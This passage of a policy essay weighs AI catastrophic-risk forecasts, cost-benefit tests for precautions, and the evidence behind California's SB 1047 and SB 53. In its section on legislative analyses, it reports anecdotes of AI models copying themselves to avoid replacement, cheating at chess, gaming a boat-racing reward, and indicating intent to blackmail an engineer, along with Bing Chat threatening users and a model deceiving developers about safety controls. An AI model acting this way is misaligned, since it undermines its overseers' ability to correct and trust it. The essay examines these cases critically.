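Taken literally, these answers mean that the risk had already increased fivefold, but a later survey did not show that increase. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 people that began after Active Site contacted the institute in August 2025 about its laboratory trial. The participants' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak caused by people in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, but it suggests that a high score on the virology test alarmed people less after it happened than when they had only imagined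 it.

The same 77 people also predicted the result of Active Site's trial, and most expected AI to help novices much more than it did. The virologists were the least accurate. Their median forecast was a 40% success rate for novices with AI, compared with the actual 5.2%. The superforecasters predicted 16%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell slightly, to 0.2%.

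The forecasters' median estimate for an outbreak would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. A conditional estimate like this is more useful to a legislator than a bare probability, because it identifies an experiment that somebody could run. The experts in the 2025 study put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They thought it would fall to 0.4% if companies also prevented users from getting round safeguards and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

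### Too little progress

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that participants had underestimated progress in AI. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The largest surprise was an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

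Something with a 2.3% chance does happen occasionally, and the four failures are not independent. But other forecasts were wrong in the same direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biology study, most participants expected AI to match the top virologists at least five years later than it did.

The tournament's participants expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. People underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but those who forecast the results of Active Site's trial overestimated how well novices would do when using AI in a laboratory.

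These errors give anyone whose estimate of catastrophe was low because they expected slow progress a reason to raise it. The 2026 panel's experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. But the scores don't show whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% was the better estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about long-term risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who relied on these forecasts should prefer the superforecasters'. The superforecasters did worse than the experts at predicting the AI benchmarks but better at predicting the laboratory trial.

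### One estimate worked through

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* is a post on the online forum LessWrong, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world in which only closed models with good safeguards had this ability.

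The calculation has two inputs:

expected deaths per year = added yearly chance of a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic

The author based the number of deaths on COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, and put the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. But 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000. Reaching 100,000 requires an added chance of about 0.33%, or an average pandemic that kills about 100 million people. The author points out that some pandemics could be far worse than COVID-19 and that one attack might inspire others. Either could account for the difference, but the author doesn't give a figure for either.

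Only the death toll of COVID-19 rests on data, and choosing it as the model for an amateur's attack is a judgement. The added chance is a judgement too. According to the author, it depends heavily on how many bioterrorists there are with at least some competence. A tenfold change in either input changes the answer tenfold:

| Added yearly chance | 3 million deaths | 30 million deaths | 300 million deaths |
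|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

If both inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from 300 to 3 million deaths a year. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year assumed a larger increase in the yearly chance, about 0.85 percentage points, but a smaller central death toll of 2.5 million.

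Waiting would do little to test the estimate. Even if the added chance really is 0.33% a year, there is a 97% chance that ten years will pass without such a pandemic, so ten years without one should hardly change anyone's mind.

A commenter objected that terrorists have many simpler ways to kill large numbers of people and rarely seem to try them. The author agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but thought a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce such a low probability. They disagree about the number of attackers, and intelligence agencies and criminologists may know more about this than AI researchers do.

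Despite the estimate of 100,000 deaths, the author did not want the people who worry most about AI takeover to campaign against releasing these models. Open models would help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of AI, and the author thought these benefits probably outweighed the deaths. This conclusion depends on another personal estimate, a roughly 30% chance of AI takeover. Someone who accepted the same death toll but put the chance of takeover at 0.3% would see far less benefit in releasing the models and might well want to keep them closed.

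### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people make guesses about the future whether or not they use numbers. Words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves had written that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asked by how much. Numbers make experts accountable, because others can later check who was consistently wrong. Hickman cited Metaculus users' forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as a useful example. They raised their estimate from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion.

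This is a strong argument for forecasts that people can check within a few years. The superforecasters who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance have to explain why they put it so low, while a sceptic who only said that such a result was "a long way off" can claim to have meant almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of measurable progress in AI, and Narayanan is a co-author of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the institute's standing panel. But nobody could score a forecast of extinction if it came true, and accuracy on other questions has so far been no guide to whose extinction estimate to believe.

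Readers of the essay also objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that it is tiny, or that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this in a footnote. They wrote that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates, and that possible underestimates were therefore outside the essay's scope. That is a position on who has the burden of proof, not a reason to think the risk is low. It also does not support their own prediction about restrictions, which they promised to argue for in a later essay.

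Low estimates can be just as fragile as high ones. One reader multiplied five guesses to estimate the chance of an AI takeover: 95% that people build human-level AI, 65% that they build powerful agents before making them safe becomes easy, 20% that some of these agents have the wrong goals, 50% that such agents can take over, and 15% that well-behaved AI systems fail to stop them. The result is about 1%. Raising the last three guesses to 40%, 70% and 40% brings the result to about 7%, and there is no data to show which set of guesses is better.

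Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also make an outcome look too unlikely if success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a legislator should not treat any p(doom) as a measurement, but this applies to an estimate of 0.01% as much as to one of 10%. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader accepted this standard and asked whether the policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

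## How much evidence a precaution needs

Supporters of AI safety laws answer the charge that their evidence is weak by saying that the proof a legislator needs should depend on what a law would cost and how bad the harm could be. People buy fire insurance without any sign that their house will burn, but they would want good evidence of a fire before letting anyone flood the house with water. Similarly, weak evidence might justify a cheap testing rule but fall far short of justifying a ban.

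European law contains a similar idea, the precautionary principle. As *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) describes it, governments should not postpone action against serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain, provided that doing nothing is riskier than a proportionate measure. This condition matters most, because someone still has to compare the risk of doing nothing with the risk of acting.

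### When a measure pays for itself

A measure is worth its cost if

p × L × r > C

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, L is the loss the catastrophe would cause, r is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C is the measure's cost. Dividing both sides by L × r gives C / (L × r), the lowest probability at which the measure is worth its cost.

The two measures below are invented, and both address a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion.

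| | Testing rule | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 million | $50 billion |
| Share of the risk removed | 10% | 50% |
| Benefit if the catastrophe were otherwise certain | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| Pays if the probability is above | 0.1% | 10% |

Two legislators who put the probability at 0.5% and 8% disagree by a factor of 16, but both should vote for the testing rule and against the restriction. At 11%, the restriction would have a net gain of $5 billion, but the testing rule would still be better, with a net gain of $10.9 billion. The restriction is better only above about 12.5%.

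Mistakes also cost more when the measure is expensive. Suppose a legislator approves the restriction believing the probability is 15%, but the true figure is 1%. The public then pays $50 billion for a benefit worth $5 billion. If the legislator approves the testing rule when the true figure is 0.01%, the public pays $100 million for a benefit worth $10 million. The first mistake wastes 500 times as much money as the second.

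How much of the risk a precaution would remove is often as uncertain as the probability of catastrophe. If the testing rule removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the probability must be above 1% to justify it. In the fight over SB 1047, the two sides argued at length about the likelihood of a catastrophe and the cost of the bill, but said much less about how far audits and safety protocols would reduce the danger.

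Economists have tried this kind of calculation with more realistic figures. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. On average, that would save 181,500 American lives. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, and discount the total because the benefit comes later. This puts the benefit at $646 billion, which is more than the package would cost.

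Shulman and Thornley's proposed spending would fail a cost-benefit test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points, and their estimate of 0.1 is a judgement. The calculation is also weak evidence about AI laws in particular, because most of the money would go on preparing for pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, looks at AI alone. If the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1% and spending can remove up to half of it, the best amount to spend in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year. If the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays the same, the best amount is zero. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Estimates of extinction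 risk often differ by a factor of ten or more, which is enough to change the best amount in this model from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

A threshold does not help someone who cannot tell whether the probability is above or below it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for proposals to protect AI systems that might be sentient, and the problem applies equally to the restriction in the table. It largely does not affect the testing rule, since many people who disagree about the risk would still put it above 0.1%.

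### Extinction, hidden costs and rules that backfire

The formula gives strange results when the loss is human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares the formula to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction is infinitely bad because it prevents all future lives, any probability of it above zero justifies any sacrifice to prevent it.

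A large but finite loss can have the same effect. At $10 million each, the value Jones uses, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion. The $50 billion restriction would then be worth its cost if the probability of extinction were above about 1 in 33,000, and nobody can tell whether a risk like this is above or below such a figure.

Shulman and Thornley concede part of the objection, saying that the argument from future generations "overshoots". A government that took it seriously might build underground colonies or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from risky technology, and cut pensions and medical care to afford this. Voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley want governments to count only what living citizens would pay for their own safety. This avoids infinite values, but the calculation above already leaves out future generations, and a very small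 probability is still enough to justify a precaution.

A firmer limit on precaution comes from counting the lives it could cost as well as those it could save. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) calculates what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI. The answer is 33% under one standard assumption about how much people value extra income, and 2% or less if they value it less as they get richer. But if AI would also halve death rates, they should accept about 25% even under the second assumption. These figures vary too much with the assumptions to be treated as advice, but they show that a huge potential loss does not make every restriction worthwhile, because a restriction can cost lives if it delays cures for cancer or heart disease.

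Critics also doubt that the rules would cost as little as they seem to. If the testing rule delayed useful products and so cost $5 billion, it would take a probability above 5% to justify it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that restrictions also tend to grow. Rivals can match the best models within months, so a government that wants to stop a capability from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop.

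Their historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This is a fair warning about precautions, but they do not inevitably grow, and a legislator who votes for testing can later vote against a ban. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves regard voluntary testing before release as a relatively mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

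Regulators can keep costs down by choosing each test according to the evidence so far. European Union law requires a measure to be suitable for its purpose, no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not clearly more burdensome than its benefits justify. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies these requirements to tests of AI models. For hacking, it suggests that a regulator could begin with a cheap test that shows the model which piece of code contains a flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. Passing proves little, because real attackers get no such help, so a model that passes would go on to more realistic and expensive tests. The team, some of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office, admit that there is no settled method for weighing what a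 test reveals against the burden it imposes.

A restriction can also increase the risk, which makes r negative. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would leave many products dependent on the same models. One flaw could then affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would also have the access they need to study safety.

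Suppose there is a 60% chance that the $50 billion restriction halves the risk and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by half. On average it reduces the risk by only 10%, so it is worth its cost only if the probability of catastrophe is above 50%. If the chances are reversed, the restriction raises the risk on average, and no probability of catastrophe can justify it. The possibility that a rule backfires is also the best answer to Pascal's wager, because a bigger loss multiplies the damage from a bad rule as well as the benefit from a good one. But critics who rely on this answer need some evidence that a rule is likely to backfire, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also a forecast.

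### Laws that produce evidence

The case for a rule that imposes little burden is strongest when the rule would supply the missing evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell made this argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), responding to Lofgren, Newsom and others who had asked for better evidence before legislating. They agreed that policy needs evidence but argued that AI companies hold much of it and have good reasons to keep it to themselves.

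Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat, launched in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Lawyers also warn companies about putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's worried email can help the other side win a lawsuit. A company that looks hard for problems and records them therefore takes a legal risk that a careless competitor avoids.

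Casper and colleagues add that a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used calls for evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted research that cast doubt on the dangers, then said that scientists needed to know more. They ask readers to match three quotations to their sources: congressional testimony on tobacco from 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a letter about AI by Lofgren and other members of Congress.

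The quotations do sound alike, but someone with a good reason to wait would use much the same words. Tobacco companies were also disputing harm that researchers had documented, whereas catastrophic harm from AI is still mostly a forecast. The ozone layer is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

Nor does industry influence always favour reassurance, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings about their own models show.

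Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to pass a process rule now.

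They list 15 aims for such rules. Developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks, allow an independent outside assessment, and report serious incidents. Governments would set up AI institutes and protect whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one, though some American states have since passed disclosure laws.

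A simple calculation supports their argument. Suppose a legislator thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk of the $1 trillion catastrophe is 1%, and a 20% chance that it is 30%. The average is 6.8%, too low to justify the $50 billion restriction. But a study that could reveal the true figure would have a 20% chance of showing that the restriction is worth $100 billion more than it costs, so the study is worth up to $20 billion. A study that could not change anyone's decision would be worth nothing, which is a good reason to design reporting rules around particular decisions.

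The paper is weakest on costs. Casper and colleagues call the downside of asking some companies for unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" but give no figure. They point out that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, but a legal duty burdens a company more than a promise does, because the company can be punished for breaking it. One of the 15 aims would also let courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors'. That might well improve safety, but it goes beyond paperwork.

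One of their main targets was a 2024 statement by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 others, including Fei-Fei Li and Narayanan. The statement, on Stanford RegLab's website, warned that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Casper and colleagues thought its goals were too vague for anyone to know when policymakers had met them. They also complained that five of its signatories, including Li, had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect.

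In July 2025 Bommasani and a slightly different group published a fuller proposal in the journal Science that meets much of this criticism. They disclose company ties, including Li's, and acknowledge that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited uncertainty to hold back regulation. They say policymakers should not remain idle while evidence is limited. The group wants governments to encourage testing before release, require major companies to disclose more about safety, and monitor the harm AI does in use. They also want legal protection for outside researchers, since companies can ban them for trying to get round a model's safeguards, even to test its safety.

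All of these proposals closely match items on Casper and colleagues' list, so the two groups now disagree mainly about emphasis. Bommasani's group warns against relying entirely on computing power or cost to decide which developers a law covers, but Casper and colleagues accept these rough measures when the main consequence is extra documentation. Bommasani's group also points out that what counts as evidence varies by field. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts. A demand for "evidence-based" AI policy is therefore incomplete until someone says which kind of evidence would be enough.

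One way to settle how much evidence a precaution needs is to agree in advance what should happen if a test gives a particular result. Transformer described such "if-then commitments" in 2024. For instance, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to secure it against theft and reliably prevent it from giving such advice. Until then, the developer would only have to make a plan and keep testing. People who disagree about whether the danger will ever arise can still agree on the response. Transformer suggested that critics who refuse to name any result that would justify action want to prevent regulation altogether.

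However, the trigger works only if a test can detect the ability. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. A commitment must therefore also cover what happens when the test result is unclear.

### Policies that help whatever the risk

This uncertainty matters less for the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which would be useful even if the risk were negligible. To guard against biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. To guard against hacking, they recommend helping hospitals, schools and power companies find and repair flaws in their software. They also support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, some of which SB 1047 contained.

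Shulman and Thornley give a good example of such a policy that passes the test without any forecast about AI. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. The size of the loss and its probability both come from experience, so the main judgement left is whether the measures would reduce the risk by that much.

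These policies can also appeal to people whose main interest is economic. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries compete over the long run for AI's benefits minus the costs of accidents and misuse, so preparing for such problems can be an advantage.

But useful policies can be expensive. Shulman and Thornley's package, which consists mostly of this kind of preparation, costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such preparation needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the US federal government has not been good at providing.

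Some policy choices still depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Screening DNA orders would do little to stop a model that had escaped human control. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to AI partly because it helps defenders, but concede that open models could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. A legislator who takes that danger seriously has to judge its likelihood, however poor the available estimates are.

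### Two meanings of equal scrutiny

Equal scrutiny could mean that legislators demand equally strong proof for claims of risk and claims of benefit or safety, or that both kinds of claim must be equally open to checking.

The best argument for requiring equal proof is that it stops people from choosing a standard to suit their conclusion. A study too small to show that a model doubles a novice's chance of success may also be too small to show that the model makes no difference. Mistakes in either direction can kill people, by allowing an attack or delaying a medicine. A common standard would also expose selective doubt. Lofgren saw ample evidence of discrimination by AI, but Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, as saying that there was no "massive evidence" of it. If critics don't apply the same standard to every harm, their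 claim that there is not enough evidence may only reflect their dislike of the law.

However, legislators who require equally strong proof of danger and of safety may find that neither claim meets the standard, as in Active Site's laboratory trial. The outcome then depends on the default rule. Uncertainty benefits a company that may release its model until someone proves it dangerous, but hurts one that must first prove its model safe.

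Many people on both sides want the burden of proof to be unequal. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict other people's freedom. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes the opposite approach, in which the promoters of a technology must justify it. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), several researchers have proposed that developers be required to show that their systems meet a regulator's standards, because developers know more about those systems than regulators do. A government owes people reasons for restricting them, and the company with the data is usually best placed to produce the evidence, but neither principle changes how strong a particular study is.

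A standard of openness is easier to apply to everyone than a standard of proof. A legislator may need less proof for a testing rule than for a ban, but should be able to check the evidence for either. Legislators should also be able to check the evidence behind Anthropic's red teaming, Encina's prediction that companies would leave California, and claims about AI's benefits. *Regulating AI*, which examined reports by state policy committees, found that industry had disproportionate influence and that the committees barely considered slowing or refusing the adoption of AI.

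Openness does not make a weak study strong, and legislators must still decide how much proof is enough. The consequences of a mistake are a better guide than whether a claim is alarming or comforting. Legislators need stronger evidence to end testing of a powerful model on a claim that it is safe than to begin testing on a claim that it is dangerous. They also need strong evidence to close down a whole field of research on a claim of danger.

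## Laws passed after the SB 1047 veto and the evidence behind them

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for advice from a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report became the main source of evidence for SB 53, the bill Senator Wiener wrote to follow SB 1047.

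### The California report

This group is hard to accuse of alarmism. Li had opposed SB 1047, and both she and Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, had signed the 2024 statement warning against significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks. The reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. More than 60 outside responses followed, at least a quarter each from academics, companies and civil society groups.

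The team reviewed existing research and history and did not run experiments. It argued that simulations, deliberate attacks on models and comparisons with earlier technologies should also count as evidence, because the science of testing AI was too immature for policymakers to rely on randomised trials as they often do in medicine. It pointed out, for example, that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. The physics behind that prediction is more reliable than any theory AI researchers have.

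The historical comparisons support the narrower point that a government should not assume a company will volunteer what it knows, since tobacco and oil companies kept known dangers from the public. The comparisons are not evidence of what AI companies have found, and the team wrote that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it lacked "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks, a phrase quoted in a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. His experts, Bommasani and colleagues, reported that the computation used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and the amount of training data about two and a half times. But they told him that the trajectory was unknown. They reported that experts disagreed about whether abilities would advance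 slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that there was partial evidence for all three views.

For its account of the risks, the team relied on the International AI Safety Report, a review that Bengio led with 96 experts and advisers nominated by 30 countries. The report cites clear evidence of harm from scams, fake sexual images, bias and privacy violations. It describes "unclear but growing evidence" for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large effects on jobs. Some experts thought this second group of risks was decades away, and others thought society-wide harm could come within months. The California team called the evidence inconclusive and advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk.

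A few paragraphs later its tone is more urgent. It says that evidence of weapons risks from novices, and of models escaping control, had grown "even since the release of the draft" in March 2025. Most of the support comes from five company documents:

- OpenAI rated a model as "Medium" risk for weapons, hacking and autonomy in February.
- Anthropic wrote the same month that its next model might well need stricter safeguards.
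- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for hacking.
- OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.
- Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May.

The two February documents predate the draft, so they can't show what had changed since it came out. Three of the five statements are also partly forecasts about later models. The companies' agreement is some evidence, because each tested its own models, but none of the statements includes a measured effect on what a person can do.

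The main biological evidence from elsewhere was the Virology Capabilities Test. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's o3 "outperforms 94% of expert virologists", but didn't say that the test was a set of written questions. They described no trial with a control group. They could have strengthened their case by mentioning Anthropic's small planning trial with Opus 4, or made it more balanced by including the two negative studies of January 2024.

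The report openly attributes most of this evidence to the companies' "own reporting", and its main recommendations address that weakness. It calls for companies to publish more about their safety tests, for outsiders to check the results, and for the law to protect researchers and employees who report problems. It sums up this approach as "trust but verify". In June 2025, though, legislators had mostly been given company claims that outsiders had not verified.

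### The evidence put to legislators on SB 53

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave the fullest account of the evidence for SB 53 in an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The analysis is clearly better than those of SB 1047. On the first page, staff included the critics' objection that the evidence was too limited to justify regulation. They answered it with the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may prove unnecessary and waiting may leave society unprepared. They also called the catastrophic risks "more speculative" than harms such as deepfakes and bias.

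| | SB 1047 analyses, 2024 | SB 53 analyses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources on catastrophic risk | Open letters, the Asilomar Principles, a think-tank report | An international scientific review, research papers, company documents |
| Tests of AI systems | Mentioned without results | Several described, with results |
| Extinction statement | Quoted, with famous signatories named | Quoted, without names |
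| Trials of weapons uplift with a control group | None | None |

However, staff chose the tests poorly. For biological weapons, they relied on the 2023 MIT classroom exercise, which had no control group, a flaw critics had pointed out almost two years earlier. Staff cited a randomised trial elsewhere in the analysis, but it tested how persuasive chatbots are.

For chemical weapons, they described a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design program to reward toxicity, and the program produced 40,000 potential warfare agents in six hours. It was a specialised tool, not a general-purpose frontier model of the kind SB 53 covers. If anything, the experiment supports Newsom's remark that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones.

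The evidence on loss of control was a series of anecdotes. A program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and other models cheated at chess or copied themselves to avoid replacement. Staff did not mention that a researcher had helped GPT-4 with the CAPTCHA. That same month, Summerfield and colleagues criticised the CAPTCHA story and the chess study, probably too late for staff to consider their criticism.

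They had time to do so before the next hearing, on 11 September, but the analysis for it by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeats both examples and the MIT exercise. Staff did correct one detail, changing July's statement that Claude "blackmailed the engineer" in a test to say that it "indicated an intent to blackmail". In both versions, staff wrote that these behaviours occurred in research settings, that experts disagreed considerably about the risk, and that the body of evidence was small but growing.

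Staff also considered marginal risk, which their predecessors had removed from the definition of critical harm in SB 1047. They quoted the California report's advice to ask what AI adds beyond a search engine. They answered that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide that person through making a previously unknown one. They gave no source for this. A few pages earlier, they had written that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons "at least in theory".

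Active Site was running a laboratory trial on a related question that summer, but the results came out five months after the vote. Legislators could still have asked for the studies that already existed.

### How "unclear" disappeared

The California report's phrase "unclear but growing evidence" lost the word "unclear" in some later uses. In the July analysis of SB 53, a statement from Wiener, the bill's author, says the report "emphasized the growing evidence for risk of severe harm". The bill's findings, as they stood that month, said "there is growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. The findings in SB 1047 had said only that future AI "may" have such potential. SB 53's sponsors, however, quoted the report's phrase in full in their letter of support.

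The same evidence also appeared in several documents. The California report quoted OpenAI's "on the cusp" sentence, and the committee's July analysis repeated it from the report. Wiener's press release quoted the report's summary of what the companies had found. A legislator who read all of these might have thought that several bodies had reached the same conclusion, when most of them were repeating the companies' results.

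Senators received less detail than the Assembly committee. The document that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) prepared for their final vote describes no test of any AI model. It says frontier models "carry the potential for catastrophic risks" and reprints Wiener's statement and the sponsors' letter. Both still said the attorney general could change which companies the law covered, a power legislators had removed a week earlier.

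The vote totals are a poor measure of the evidence. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May, before the California report came out and before Wiener added the main safety duties. The Assembly passed the final version 45–7 on 12 September, the day after the committee hearing.

Opponents still complained about speculation, but more mildly. Chamber of Progress, which had dismissed the dangers behind SB 1047 as fiction, now said that the definition of catastrophic risk covered hypothetical scenarios that "may not reflect real-world AI capabilities". It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the July bill. The California Chamber of Commerce did not dispute that some models could be dangerous. It repeated its 2024 complaint about dangerous small models and cited the governor's experts in arguing against the bill.

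The charge had good support on one point, the choice of which companies the law covers. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against using training computation alone to make that choice, and had also cautioned against ordinary measures of company size. In July, committee staff cited the first piece of advice as a reason to add a revenue threshold, even though revenue is a measure of company size. The final law's full duties apply to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

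### What SB 53 requires and what it left out

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their test results when they release a model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the law protects employees who act as whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

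SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's release ban or shutdown requirement. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while SB 1047 set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first offence that caused harm. Wiener's office said SB 53 created no new liability for harms caused by AI.

A release ban depends on reliable tests, which Lofgren had said did not yet exist. Her objection is much weaker against SB 53, which requires companies to report their tests and the results. A company with poor tests can comply by publishing them, and outsiders can then see that they are poor.

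Mistakes also cost less. California's justice department expected to spend about $2 million a year on its duties under the bill, though this estimate seems to predate the transfer of incident reports to the emergency office. That spending would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly probability of a $1 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points, or of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 500,000. This calculation excludes companies' own costs, for which neither side gave a figure in the committee analyses.

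This makes it easier to defend SB 53 on weak evidence, but the case depends on the law producing better evidence. Several of the cuts that legislators made between July and September reduce what it will produce:

| July version, as the committee proposed to amend it | Final version |
|---|---|
| Yearly independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Developers say how far outsiders could reproduce their tests | No such requirement |
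| Developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally | Confidential summaries go to the state |
| Any theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Reaching a danger threshold for the first time is a reportable incident | Not listed as an incident |
| Whistleblower protection covers contractors | Employees only |

The change to the rule on theft is hard to justify on grounds of evidence. Stolen weights cannot be recovered, and a thief might not use them for months. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn from quickly, and AI catastrophes should be too rare as well. SB 53 keeps one useful category of near miss. A developer must report a model that deceives it about safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic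 risk.

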